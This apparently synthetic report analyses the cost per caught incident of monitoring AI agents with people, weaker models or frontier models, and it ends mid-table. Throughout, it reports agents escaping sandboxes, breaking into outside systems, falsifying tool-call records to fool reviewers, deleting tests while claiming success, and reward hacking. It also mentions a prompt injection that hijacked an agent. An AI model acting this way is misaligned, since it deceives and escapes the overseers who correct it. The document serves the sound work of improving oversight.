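# Cost per caught incident: comparing human, weaker-model and frontier-model monitoring of AI agents

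## What cost per caught incident measures

Cost per caught incident is the amount an organisation spends on monitoring AI agents over some period, divided by the number of real incidents the monitoring catches in that period. If it spends $400,000 in a month and catches 80 incidents, each catch costs $5,000. The calculation is the same for monitoring by people, cheap AI models or the most capable models available, so the results can be compared directly.

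An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by editing files, running code, sending messages or moving money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, report that such "action" tools made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. An agent session is one stretch of work by an agent, including everything it read, wrote and did.

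Some agent sessions go wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a March 2026 incident in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to hold them, and got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Outsiders can also cause failures, as when text hidden in a webpage steered Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details.

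For this ratio, an incident is a session in which the agent did something harmful or unauthorised, under a definition the organisation fixed in advance. The cause doesn't matter, so a hijacked agent counts the same as one that overstepped unprompted. Severity doesn't matter either unless the definition includes it, which is a weakness of counting. A badly written summary and an irreversible bank transfer each count as one incident if the definition covers both. By contrast, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ranks the need for monitoring by the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it.

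### The three kinds of monitor

A monitor is a person or an AI system that examines sessions and flags suspicious ones. An alert is a flag that someone has to investigate, and a caught incident is an incident that a monitor flagged and an investigation confirmed.

Human monitors are usually the most expensive per session, and they need to know the field they are judging. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When the system flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer has to work out whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

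A trusted weaker model is a less capable AI model that people use as a monitor because they think it is too weak to deliberately deceive its overseers. "Trusted" means only that the model is unlikely to cover for a misbehaving agent. It may not understand what a much more capable agent is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it has more compute to reason with, but this also makes it more expensive to run.

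A frontier monitor is built on one of the most capable models available. It can follow more of what the agent did, but it may share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to read the transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR found that the AI often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

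AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A working system may well combine several kinds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come next, and people respond at the end.

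### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

A blocking check examines an agent's action before it takes effect and can stop it, while a later review examines what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the two as separate measures, and they have different costs.

*ScopeJudge* (2026) studies blocking by testing AI judges that check whether offensive security agents, which probe computer systems for weaknesses, stay within an agreed scope. Any violation the judge misses goes ahead, while a false alarm makes a person review a legitimate action. Enough false alarms lead to approval fatigue, where people stop reviewing actions properly.

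With a later review, the harm may be done before anyone sees the alert. The catch still has value because people can limit the damage, repair it and prevent the next incident, but it is worth less when the action can't be undone. Its value also depends heavily on how long the alert takes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

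The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a flag does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect when an agent is about to leak information. At a threshold that allowed flags on about 5% of individual calls, 59% of episodes drew at least one flag. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends the call to a reviewer, but if a flag halts the agent, most episodes would stop early. With a stricter threshold, set to halt at most 5% of the episodes where the agent refused to leak, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

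Cost per caught incident works best for monitoring that reviews actions after they run. Checks that can block an action before it runs add the cost of delays and of good work stopped by mistake, and it is harder to confirm that a blocked action would have been an incident.

### The reference case

An invented organisation makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It reviews sessions after they end, and every number in this list is an assumption, not a measurement:

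- 1,000,000 agent sessions a month
- 100 of those sessions contain an incident
- $2 of compute per session
- $10 for a person to read a session
- $30 for a person to investigate an alert

The base rate, the share of sessions that contain an incident, is therefore 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The agents cost $2 million a month to run. Having people read every session would cost $10 million, five times as much, and each catch would cost $100,000 even if the readers missed nothing. Reading a random sample doesn't lower the cost per catch, because a sample of 10,000 sessions costs $100,000 to read and contains, on average, one incident. The only way to lower it is to have people read the sessions most likely to contain one.

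The $30 covers deciding whether an alert is real. Working out everything that happened in a serious incident can cost far more. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage alone to analyse the Hugging Face case.

Now suppose that the organisation has an AI monitor which flags 80% of incidents and 1% of harmless sessions (two more assumptions). A month looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
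|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an incident | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all incidents that the monitoring catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%, provided the investigators recognise every incident they are sent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are incidents, here 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. Investigators therefore open 126 alerts for each incident they catch. At $30 an alert, investigation costs $302,370 a month, or $3,780 per catch, excluding the cost of the monitor itself.

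Lowering the false alarm rate reduces the investigation cost per catch much more than improving recall does, because when incidents are this rare, investigators spend nearly all their time on harmless sessions. Catching all 100 incidents at the same false alarm rate would only bring the cost down to about $3,030 per catch. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with recall still at 80%, would bring it down to about $405.

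### Why the base rate matters so much

The relation between the four quantities is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

When the base rate is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false alarm rate is tiny too. Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of security detection rules, treats it as the starting point for later research on excessive false alerts.

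Tests on AI agents show the same effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined detectors for failed agent runs in airline and retail tasks. Precision was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the test data, where 87% of runs were failures. It would be much lower if failures were rare. By the paper's calculation, a detector with a recall of 63% and a false alarm rate of 10% would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. At the base rate of the reference case, the same formula gives about one real alert in 1,600.

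A detector can rank runs well and still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are attacks and the threshold is set to target 80% recall, the detector produces about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision at that attack rate is 0.117 when the harmless runs are all ordinary ones, and 0.039 when they are all "hard negatives", which the detector more easily mistakes for attacks. The false alarm rate therefore depends partly on the work the agents do, and a rate measured on one company's traffic may not carry over to another's.

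In practice, the choice of monitor and threshold often depends on how many alerts people can investigate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines the false alarm rate an organisation can tolerate, and cites a 2024 protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues in which only 2% of agent runs could go to human review. In the reference case, reviewing 2% of sessions would mean 20,000 reviews a month, at a cost of $600,000. Some monitors can't meet such a limit at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

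### Why compare monitoring this way

Organisations usually describe their monitoring by how much they spend or how much they cover, but neither shows how many incidents they catch. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring overhead, the compute used for monitoring as a share of the compute being monitored, was roughly 20%. In the reference case that would be $400,000 a month, which could mean 80 catches at $5,000 each or four at $100,000 each. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents lies outside its monitoring. That is impressive coverage, but a monitor can process every session and still miss most of what is wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor according to engineering budgets rather than risk. Counting catches would at least let companies judge those budgets by what the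 monitoring finds.

Researchers often publish the figures needed to calculate cost per caught incident without calculating it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), for instance, gives detection rates and token use separately. Its full AI audit detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones, using about 47,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. A version that called the auditor only when tuned rules triggered it detected 72.8% of unsafe runs, wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe ones and used about 14,600 tokens per run.

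If those rates held in the reference case, and they may well not, the full audit would catch about nine more incidents a month and raise about 59,000 more false alarms. Investigating those alarms would cost about $1.8 million, or around $200,000 for each additional catch. This is the marginal cost of strengthening the monitoring, and it is twice what each catch costs when people read sessions at random. The average investigation cost, about $43,000 per catch, would hide how expensive the additional catches are.

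A few studies come closer to measuring this ratio. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they failed. It found that a small conventional detector caught four to eight times as many of these cases per unit of human review effort as an AI judge did. This measure is close to the inverse of cost per catch, counting only human review effort. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) divides cost by the money protected instead of the number of incidents caught. Running its fraud detector on a set of small agent payments cost $138 and protected $18. Human review accounted for $123 of the cost, at an assumed $1 per item.

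Cost per caught incident is a proposed metric, not an established standard. The idea comes from content moderation and security operations, where organisations have long paid people to search large volumes for rare harms. The metric can make a poor monitor look good. A monitor that flags only the most blatant incident of the month may have a very low cost per catch but a recall of 1%, so the two numbers need to appear together. Cost per catch also falls when agents misbehave more often, even if the monitor hasn't changed. If incidents in the reference case doubled to 200, investigation would cost about $1,900 per catch instead of $3,780. In a month without catches, the metric is undefined, whether the agents behaved perfectly or the monitor missed every incident.

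## Deciding what counts as a caught incident and estimating the missed ones

An organisation can change its count of catches without changing its monitoring, by widening the definition, counting one event several times or accepting weak evidence. It therefore needs to fix its counting rules before it sees any results. Missed incidents are harder to count because nobody has a list of them. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

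### Counting catches, step by step

The first step is to define an incident by actions that a reader can recognise in the record of a session, since intentions are much harder to establish. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a useful example. It defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of a task, or one the rules forbid, to reach a goal by a route the task wasn't meant to allow. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone, and failed attempts count. This definition was easier for AISI to apply because each of its test tasks came with a scope and rules. An office agent told to "fix the build" may have neither, so the organisation has to write default limits, for example that agents may not use passwords nobody gave them.

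The definition also needs severity levels. The reference organisation could use three:

| Level | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misled the user or broke a rule, without lasting damage | Deleted a failing test and reported the job as complete |
| 2 | Caused harm that staff can undo | Merged code into the main version without approval |
| 3 | Caused harm that staff can't undo, or that reached outsiders | Broke into another company's systems |

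*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, found both the deleted test and unapproved merges in real coding sessions.

Cost per catch at the top level will vary widely from month to month. Suppose 5 of the reference organisation's 100 monthly incidents are at level 3 and the monitor catches 4 of them. Investigation then costs about $76,000 per level 3 catch, and missing one more would raise that to about $101,000. With so few incidents, a reliable figure needs many months of data.

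The next step is to merge duplicate alerts, because one session can set off several alerts and one event can run through many sessions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts while investigating the Hugging Face incident. If every suspicious transcript counted as a catch, one event could add hundreds to the total. The simplest rule is to count linked sessions as one incident and record how many there were. The money spent investigating duplicates stays in the total cost. In the reference case each incident is a single session, so the problem doesn't arise.

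The next step is to exclude staged tests, because catching one prevents no harm. In these tests, organisations plant synthetic incidents (constructed examples of bad behaviour) to check whether monitoring detects them. If the reference organisation planted 20 a month and caught 16, including those 16 would lower its apparent investigation cost from about $3,790 to about $3,150 per catch.

An incident should count if the harm was real, even if the session was labelled a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The break-ins were real, so they belong in the count.

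An investigator then needs to confirm every catch by looking beyond the alert. The agent's own account isn't enough, since AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half of the time. The transcript can also be misleading. Charnock and colleagues report that agents learned to falsify the record of their tool calls during the Hugging Face incident, and such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed. In serious cases, the investigator should compare the transcript with logs that the agent couldn't alter.

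Confirmation has to be strict because there are so many false alarms. If investigators in the reference case wrongly confirmed only 1% of the 9,999 false alarms, they would add 100 false catches to the 80 real ones. The investigation cost would appear to fall from $3,780 to $1,680 per catch. Alerts that stay unclear after investigation should go in a separate column.

Finally, an organisation should record whether each catch came before or after the harm. To do so, it needs to know when the agent acted, when the harm occurred, when the monitor raised the alert and when someone responded. A review after the session can still catch an incident before the harm, for instance if an agent has copied a password that nobody has used yet. By contrast, one of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August, after staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that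 an earlier search had missed. Assuming 20 of the 80 catches in the reference case came before the harm, investigation costs about $15,100 per early catch. An organisation that keeps these times can later weight each catch by the loss it prevented.

### How a loose definition makes any monitor look cheap

In 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring in about 2% each. The base rate in the reference case is 0.01%, 200 times lower than either. Suppose the organisation widens its definition to include overselling, so that 20,000 of its million sessions count as incidents, and suppose recall stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 1%.

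| | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 20,000 |
| Caught incidents | 80 | 16,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,800 |
| Investigation cost | $302,370 | $774,000 |
| Investigation cost per catch | $3,780 | $48 |

The cost per catch falls by a factor of 78, but if the monitor is no better at finding the original incidents, the organisation pays more than twice as much to catch the same 80.

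Under the loose definition, even a monitor that flags sessions at random looks good. It would be right 2% of the time, so investigators would open 50 alerts for each catch, at a cost of $1,500. That is less than half what a far better monitor costs per catch under the strict definition. Comparing monitors or companies therefore requires one shared definition and a separate cost for each severity level.

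### Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions

Social media platforms have a similar problem, since they remove a great deal of harmful content but also want to know how much people still see. Facebook estimates what it calls prevalence, the share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content, by having reviewers label a sample of views. For the third quarter of 2020, it reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube's "violative view rate" works in much the same way, and was 0.16% to 0.18% in the fourth quarter.

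These estimates are useful because they don't depend on what the automated systems flagged. An organisation can estimate missed agent incidents in the same way, by having people read a random sample of unflagged sessions and scaling up the result.

The difficulty is that missed incidents may be far rarer than hate speech was on Facebook. In the reference case, the monitor misses 20 incidents among 989,921 unflagged sessions, a rate about fifty times lower. Most samples will contain none, and the organisation then has to work out what an empty sample rules out. If the true rate is p, the chance that n readings contain no incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

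(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 unflagged sessions contain no incidents, the upper bound is about 3/3,000, or 1,000 missed incidents per million sessions. Reading them costs $30,000. In the reference case, a sample of that size would contain no incidents about 94% of the time, and the organisation could conclude only that it misses between zero and about 1,000 incidents a month. With 80 caught incidents, its recall could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%.

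A bound of 10 per million needs 300,000 readings that find no incidents. At $10 each, they would cost $3 million, more than the $2 million a month the organisation spends on running the agents. The readings would also almost certainly find some incidents. With 20 missed incidents, they would find about six, which would put the estimated number missed at roughly 7 to 43 and recall between 65% and 92%.

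Facebook had the same problem with some of its rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda. Its samples contained too few examples for a proper estimate, so it published only an upper limit, which was 0.05% of views in several reports.

Pooling samples from several months tightens the bound. Reading 3,000 sessions a month for a year costs $360,000 and, if all are clean, gives an upper bound of about 83 per million. This only works if the agents and the monitor stay much the same all year, which seems unlikely at the current pace of change. Reviewers can also read more of the sessions that the monitor scored just below its threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling. This finds borderline misses efficiently, but incidents to which the monitor gave very low scores remain just as expensive to find, and those may be the most worrying.

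Human error also makes the estimate less reliable. If readers recognise only half of the incidents they review, the true upper bound is twice as high. If they mistake one harmless session in 10,000 for an incident, they produce about 100 false finds per million sessions, five times the number of real misses in the reference case. Each find therefore needs the same confirmation as an alert.

A sample can also include only sessions that someone recorded and knew to include. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the January incident was in a set that this search left out. For the Hugging Face investigation, Charnock and colleagues cite an estimate that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts.

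### Planting synthetic incidents

Planting incidents is much cheaper than random sampling because the organisation knows how many there are to find. If it plants 100 and the monitoring catches 80, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Investigating those 80 alerts costs $2,400 in the reference case, plus the cost of constructing the examples, while random sampling cost $3 million and gave a wider range.

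The planted sessions should go through the whole process, including human review, and the reviewers shouldn't know which sessions were planted. If the monitor flags 80% of them, later filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the ones that reach them, recall for the whole process is about 65%.

Recall on synthetic incidents is a poor guide to recall on real ones unless the two are alike, and people can only plant incidents they have thought of. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its monitoring of model training on known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitoring reliably detected around 90% of them, but nobody can run that test on hacks that are still unknown. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026)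 found that measured miss rates depend heavily on how testers prepare the test cases. Two companies that each report 80% recall on their own synthetic incidents may therefore have monitors of very different quality.

### Comparing with staff reports

People who work alongside agents notice and report some incidents. Any confirmed incident that the monitor hadn't flagged is a known miss, and collecting these reports costs very little. OpenAI has made this comparison and says its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently.

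GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from an AI governance research organisation, objects that flagging the incidents employees report means little if employees only catch obvious cases. That seems right, and small samples make the results even less informative. If staff reported ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, its recall could still be as low as 74% on the kind of incident that staff notice, and lower on everything else. The method also gets weaker as agents work unwatched for longer, because fewer people are there to notice incidents.

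### Comparing independent monitors

A second monitor can reveal what the first one missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For two monitors A and B, the estimate is

total incidents ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both.

Suppose monitor A catches 80 incidents and monitor B catches 60, including 48 that A also catches. The estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48, or 100. Together the two monitors found 92, so both missed about 8.

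The formula assumes the monitors miss incidents independently, but they often don't. Two AI models with similar training may both find the obvious incidents and both overlook the subtle ones. If the overlap were 57 instead of 48, the estimated total would be 84. The monitors would have found 83 between them, and the organisation would think it had missed one incident when it had missed 17. A probe and a model that reads transcripts probably make a better pair than two similar models, since they look at different evidence.

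Comparing a monitor with a stronger one is simpler, but it only measures agreement. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations for misuse. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures would equal recall only if the stronger classifier flagged every harmful conversation and no harmless ones. It evidently misses some harmful ones, because self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

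A second monitor can search on a scale that human readers can't. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which would have cost $4.8 billion for people to read at $10 each. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with a recall as low as 47%.

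### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

GovAI's report, by Jørgensen and Homewood, examines how the two companies test offline monitoring, its term for later review. Both use synthetic attacks. The report concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published information how well either company's monitoring works overall. As well as objecting to OpenAI's comparison with staff reports, it criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged attacks before a person sees them. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

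The report makes five recommendations. Later disclosures go furthest on the first.

1. Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of work inside OpenAI, partly to estimate this share. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, gives the results. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agent traffic that reached the company's stronger models through its Responses API, a general programming interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. At 75% coverage, a monitor with 80% recall would catch just 60% of all incidents, if incidents are equally common in the rest of the traffic. At Anthropic, according to Charnock and colleagues,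 METR found that monitoring left out traffic from outside the Claude Code tool and missed calls to subagents entirely.

2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix section on evaluating its automated offline monitoring. But Charnock and colleagues note that the company hasn't extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates filters without checking the effect on recall. An outside review exists, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they couldn't test the monitoring themselves.

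3. Report the share of those attacks that human reviewers then escalate. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September that it was unclear whether developers evaluate escalation and review thoroughly enough. METR's account of its work inside Anthropic doesn't mention any assessment of that stage.

4. Report the time between an attack and its detection. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts is a partial answer at best, since it isn't a measurement and doesn't cover the time before the monitoring system notices anything.

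5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt. In October, OpenAI described tests on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks, alongside audits of its own traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic because they happened, but they are also the ones that somebody noticed.

OpenAI has also begun to publish accounts of individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Reports like these help outsiders see what a company counts as an incident and how seriously it takes each one, but they can't supply a miss rate because they include only incidents that someone discovered.

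## Adding up what monitoring costs

So far this report has counted only what the reference organisation pays to investigate alerts. The organisation also has to build the monitor, run it and keep the records it reads. If the monitor can block actions, it will also delay agents and stop some harmless work. These burdens fall on different people, so an organisation that looks only at its own bills will miss some of them.

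| Cost | What it grows with | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the monitor | The variety of agents and failures | The builder, then its customers through the price |
| Running the monitor | The number and length of sessions | The organisation running the agents |
| Storing records | Sessions, level of detail, time kept | The same organisation and its software suppliers |
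| Investigating alerts | Alerts, most of them false | Its security or review staff |
| Delay | Actions checked before they run | People waiting for the agent |
| Harmless work blocked | False alarms | The agent's users |

### Building and maintaining the monitor

A basic monitor can be little more than a prompt for an existing model, but a very good one may be far more expensive. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, discusses spending on the order of $10–100 million, in the best case, to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents in *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026). This figure is an ambition for a research programme, not a price anyone has paid.

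Much of the work is producing sessions with reliable labels, which developers need both to train monitors and to compare them. On some tasks a program can check whether the agent misbehaved. On others, another monitor has to supply the label, so training a good monitor requires already having one. Apollo Research avoids this problem by giving the labelling monitor information the deployed one won't have, such as which attack strategy produced the session, or by letting it use far more compute. The usual way to produce the sessions is to insert failures from a library of more than 40 types into real coding sessions. Automated attackers then search for ways to evade the monitor, and the successful attacks become new training data.

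A monitor needs upkeep after it goes into service, because agents change and so do the ways they fail. For example, in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the full AI audit caught ten unsafe runs that the cheaper, rule-triggered version missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action, such as a software upgrade that wasn't on the keyword list. Someone has to keep extending such a list for as long as the monitor is in use.

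A fixed cost matters less when more sessions share it. Suppose the reference organisation alone paid for Apollo's programme and used the resulting monitor for a year, or 12 million sessions. At $10 million, the programme would add $0.83 to the cost of each session. At $100 million, it would add $8.33, four times what the agent itself costs to run. If a thousand organisations of the same size split the bill, even the higher figure would add less than one cent per session. Most organisations will therefore buy such a monitor from a developer or a specialist firm and pay their share of the fixed cost through a subscription.

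Spending more on building a monitor can also reduce the cost of running it. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the rule-triggered audit used 34,000 tokens per run before tuning and 14,600 afterwards. In Apollo Research's early results, two methods clearly improved its monitors: ensembles, where several monitors judge the same session, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. An ensemble of five costs about five times as much per session as a single monitor. Fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense, so it probably suits organisations with a lot of traffic better.

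### Running the monitor

The running cost is the number of tokens the monitor processes multiplied by the price per token. The worked example below assumes $0.02 per session. To meet that figure, tokens would have to cost about $0.42 per million for the full audit, which processes 47,800 tokens per run, and about $1.37 per million for the tuned version. So $0.02 is plausible for a small model, or for a monitor that skips most of the session, but not for a frontier model that reads everything.

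Any such price should be given with its date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. A calculation that uses last year's price may therefore greatly overstate what the same quality of monitoring costs today. Total spending may not fall as fast, because organisations often spend the savings on a better model.

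It also matters whose price it is. A company that rents a model pays the list price, while a developer monitoring its own agents pays for the chips and electricity. Public figures give only a rough idea of the gap:

- Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That is about 48 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue.
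- In the third quarter it was about 58 cents, by the figures of Sacra, an investment research firm. Anthropic blamed the change mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.
- For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites a reported gross margin of 40% at Anthropic, which implies 60 cents.
- Epoch AI also made its own estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, a gross margin of about 30%, which implies 70 cents.

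The two quarterly figures include compute that didn't serve customers, so they overstate the cost of answering a request. A reasonable guess is that the developer spends about 50 to 70 cents, possibly less, on monitoring that would cost a dollar at list price.

Compute cost can still understate what the developer gives up. If chips are scarce, those running a monitor can't serve paying customers, and the lost revenue is closer to the list price than to the compute cost. List prices are also easier to find. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* values the coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use at API prices, the rates charged to outside developers. An outsider can't estimate compute cost by simply applying a standard discount to list prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and AI chip rental prices moved in opposite directions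 this year.

Monitoring overhead avoids the problem because it compares compute with compute. But an organisation can't add a percentage of compute to its investigators' wages. To calculate a cost per catch, it has to choose a price for compute, and it should publish the price it chose.

### Keeping records and investigating alerts

A monitor that reviews a session after it ends needs a record of it. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the cost of storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would be impractical for a bank. Other companies also hold some of the data and don't share it. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and they point to network security, where tools may log only one in every 1,000 packets of data.

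Sampling whole sessions that thinly would be a poor way to find rare incidents. If the reference organisation kept one session in 1,000, its records would contain an incident about once every ten months. Keeping every session but leaving out routine detail loses much less. Deleting records early also risks losing evidence, since Anthropic discovered its January break-in only in August. Assuming storage costs one cent per session, it would add $10,000 a month to the reference organisation's bill.

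The cost of investigating alerts depends mainly on the false alarm rate, because incidents are rare. The reference case still uses the assumed $30 per investigation, although real investigations vary widely in length.

### Delay and blocked work

A monitoring budget leaves out some of the burden of checking actions before they run. The checks delay the agent and block some of its work, and *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) points out that repeated false alarms also halt a coding agent until its user responds.

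The cost of monitoring delays to a team depends on whether anyone is waiting for the agents. Suppose blocking checks added ten seconds to each session in the reference case, and a waiting person's time was worth $60 an hour. Across a million sessions a month, the delay would total about 2,800 hours. It would cost about $167,000 if someone were waiting the whole time, but almost nothing if the agents worked overnight with nobody waiting.

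An organisation can also reduce incidents by taking tools away from its agents. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a simulation study, treats this as trading monitoring costs for lost usefulness. For example, an agent that can't send email can't leak data by email, but somebody else then has to send the emails.

### Deriving the formula

For monitoring that reviews sessions afterwards, seven quantities determine the cost per catch:

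- K is the cost per caught incident
- F is the fixed cost of building and maintaining the monitor over the period
- N is the number of sessions in the period
- m is the cost of running the monitor on one session, including storage
- h is the cost of investigating one alert
- p is the base rate
- r is recall, and f is the false alarm rate

Of the N sessions, Np contain an incident and N(1 − p) are harmless. The monitor catches Npr incidents and raises N(1 − p)f false alarms. Investigators have to open both kinds of alert, so the total cost is

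F + Nm + hN[pr + (1 − p)f].

Dividing by the Npr catches gives

K = [F/N + m + h(pr + (1 − p)f)] / (pr).

N cancels out of every term except the one with F, so the number of sessions doesn't affect the ratio for a monitor with no fixed cost, as long as the other quantities stay the same. The formula also assumes that investigators recognise every real incident. If they recognise only 90%, K is about 11% higher.

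It is useful to separate the cost of investigating real incidents from everything else:

K = h + [F/N + m + h(1 − p)f] / (pr).

The first term is the cost of investigating the caught incident. The second is everything the organisation spent to find it, which equals the spending per session divided by pr, the chance that a given session contains an incident and the monitor catches it. That chance is usually tiny, so even a fraction of a cent per session can add a lot to the cost per caught incident.

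If a monitor blocks actions, the total needs two more terms. The cost of delay per session is added to m, and the cost of the harmless work that each false alarm stops is added to h in the false alarm term.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a related formula for the cost of overseeing agents. It has one price for each decision an agent makes alone and a higher price for each decision the agent passes to a person, and it can add a penalty for errors in unchecked decisions. K has no such penalty, so a missed incident only reduces the number of catches by one, even if it costs the organisation a lot of money.

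### A weaker model in the reference case

Suppose the reference organisation uses a trusted weaker model as its monitor. It already exists, so F is zero. Running it costs $0.02 per session, its recall is 70% and its false alarm rate is 0.5%. All of these are assumptions, like the rest of the reference case. In a month with a million sessions and 100 incidents, the costs are:

| | Number | Cost | Share of total |
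|---|---|---|---|
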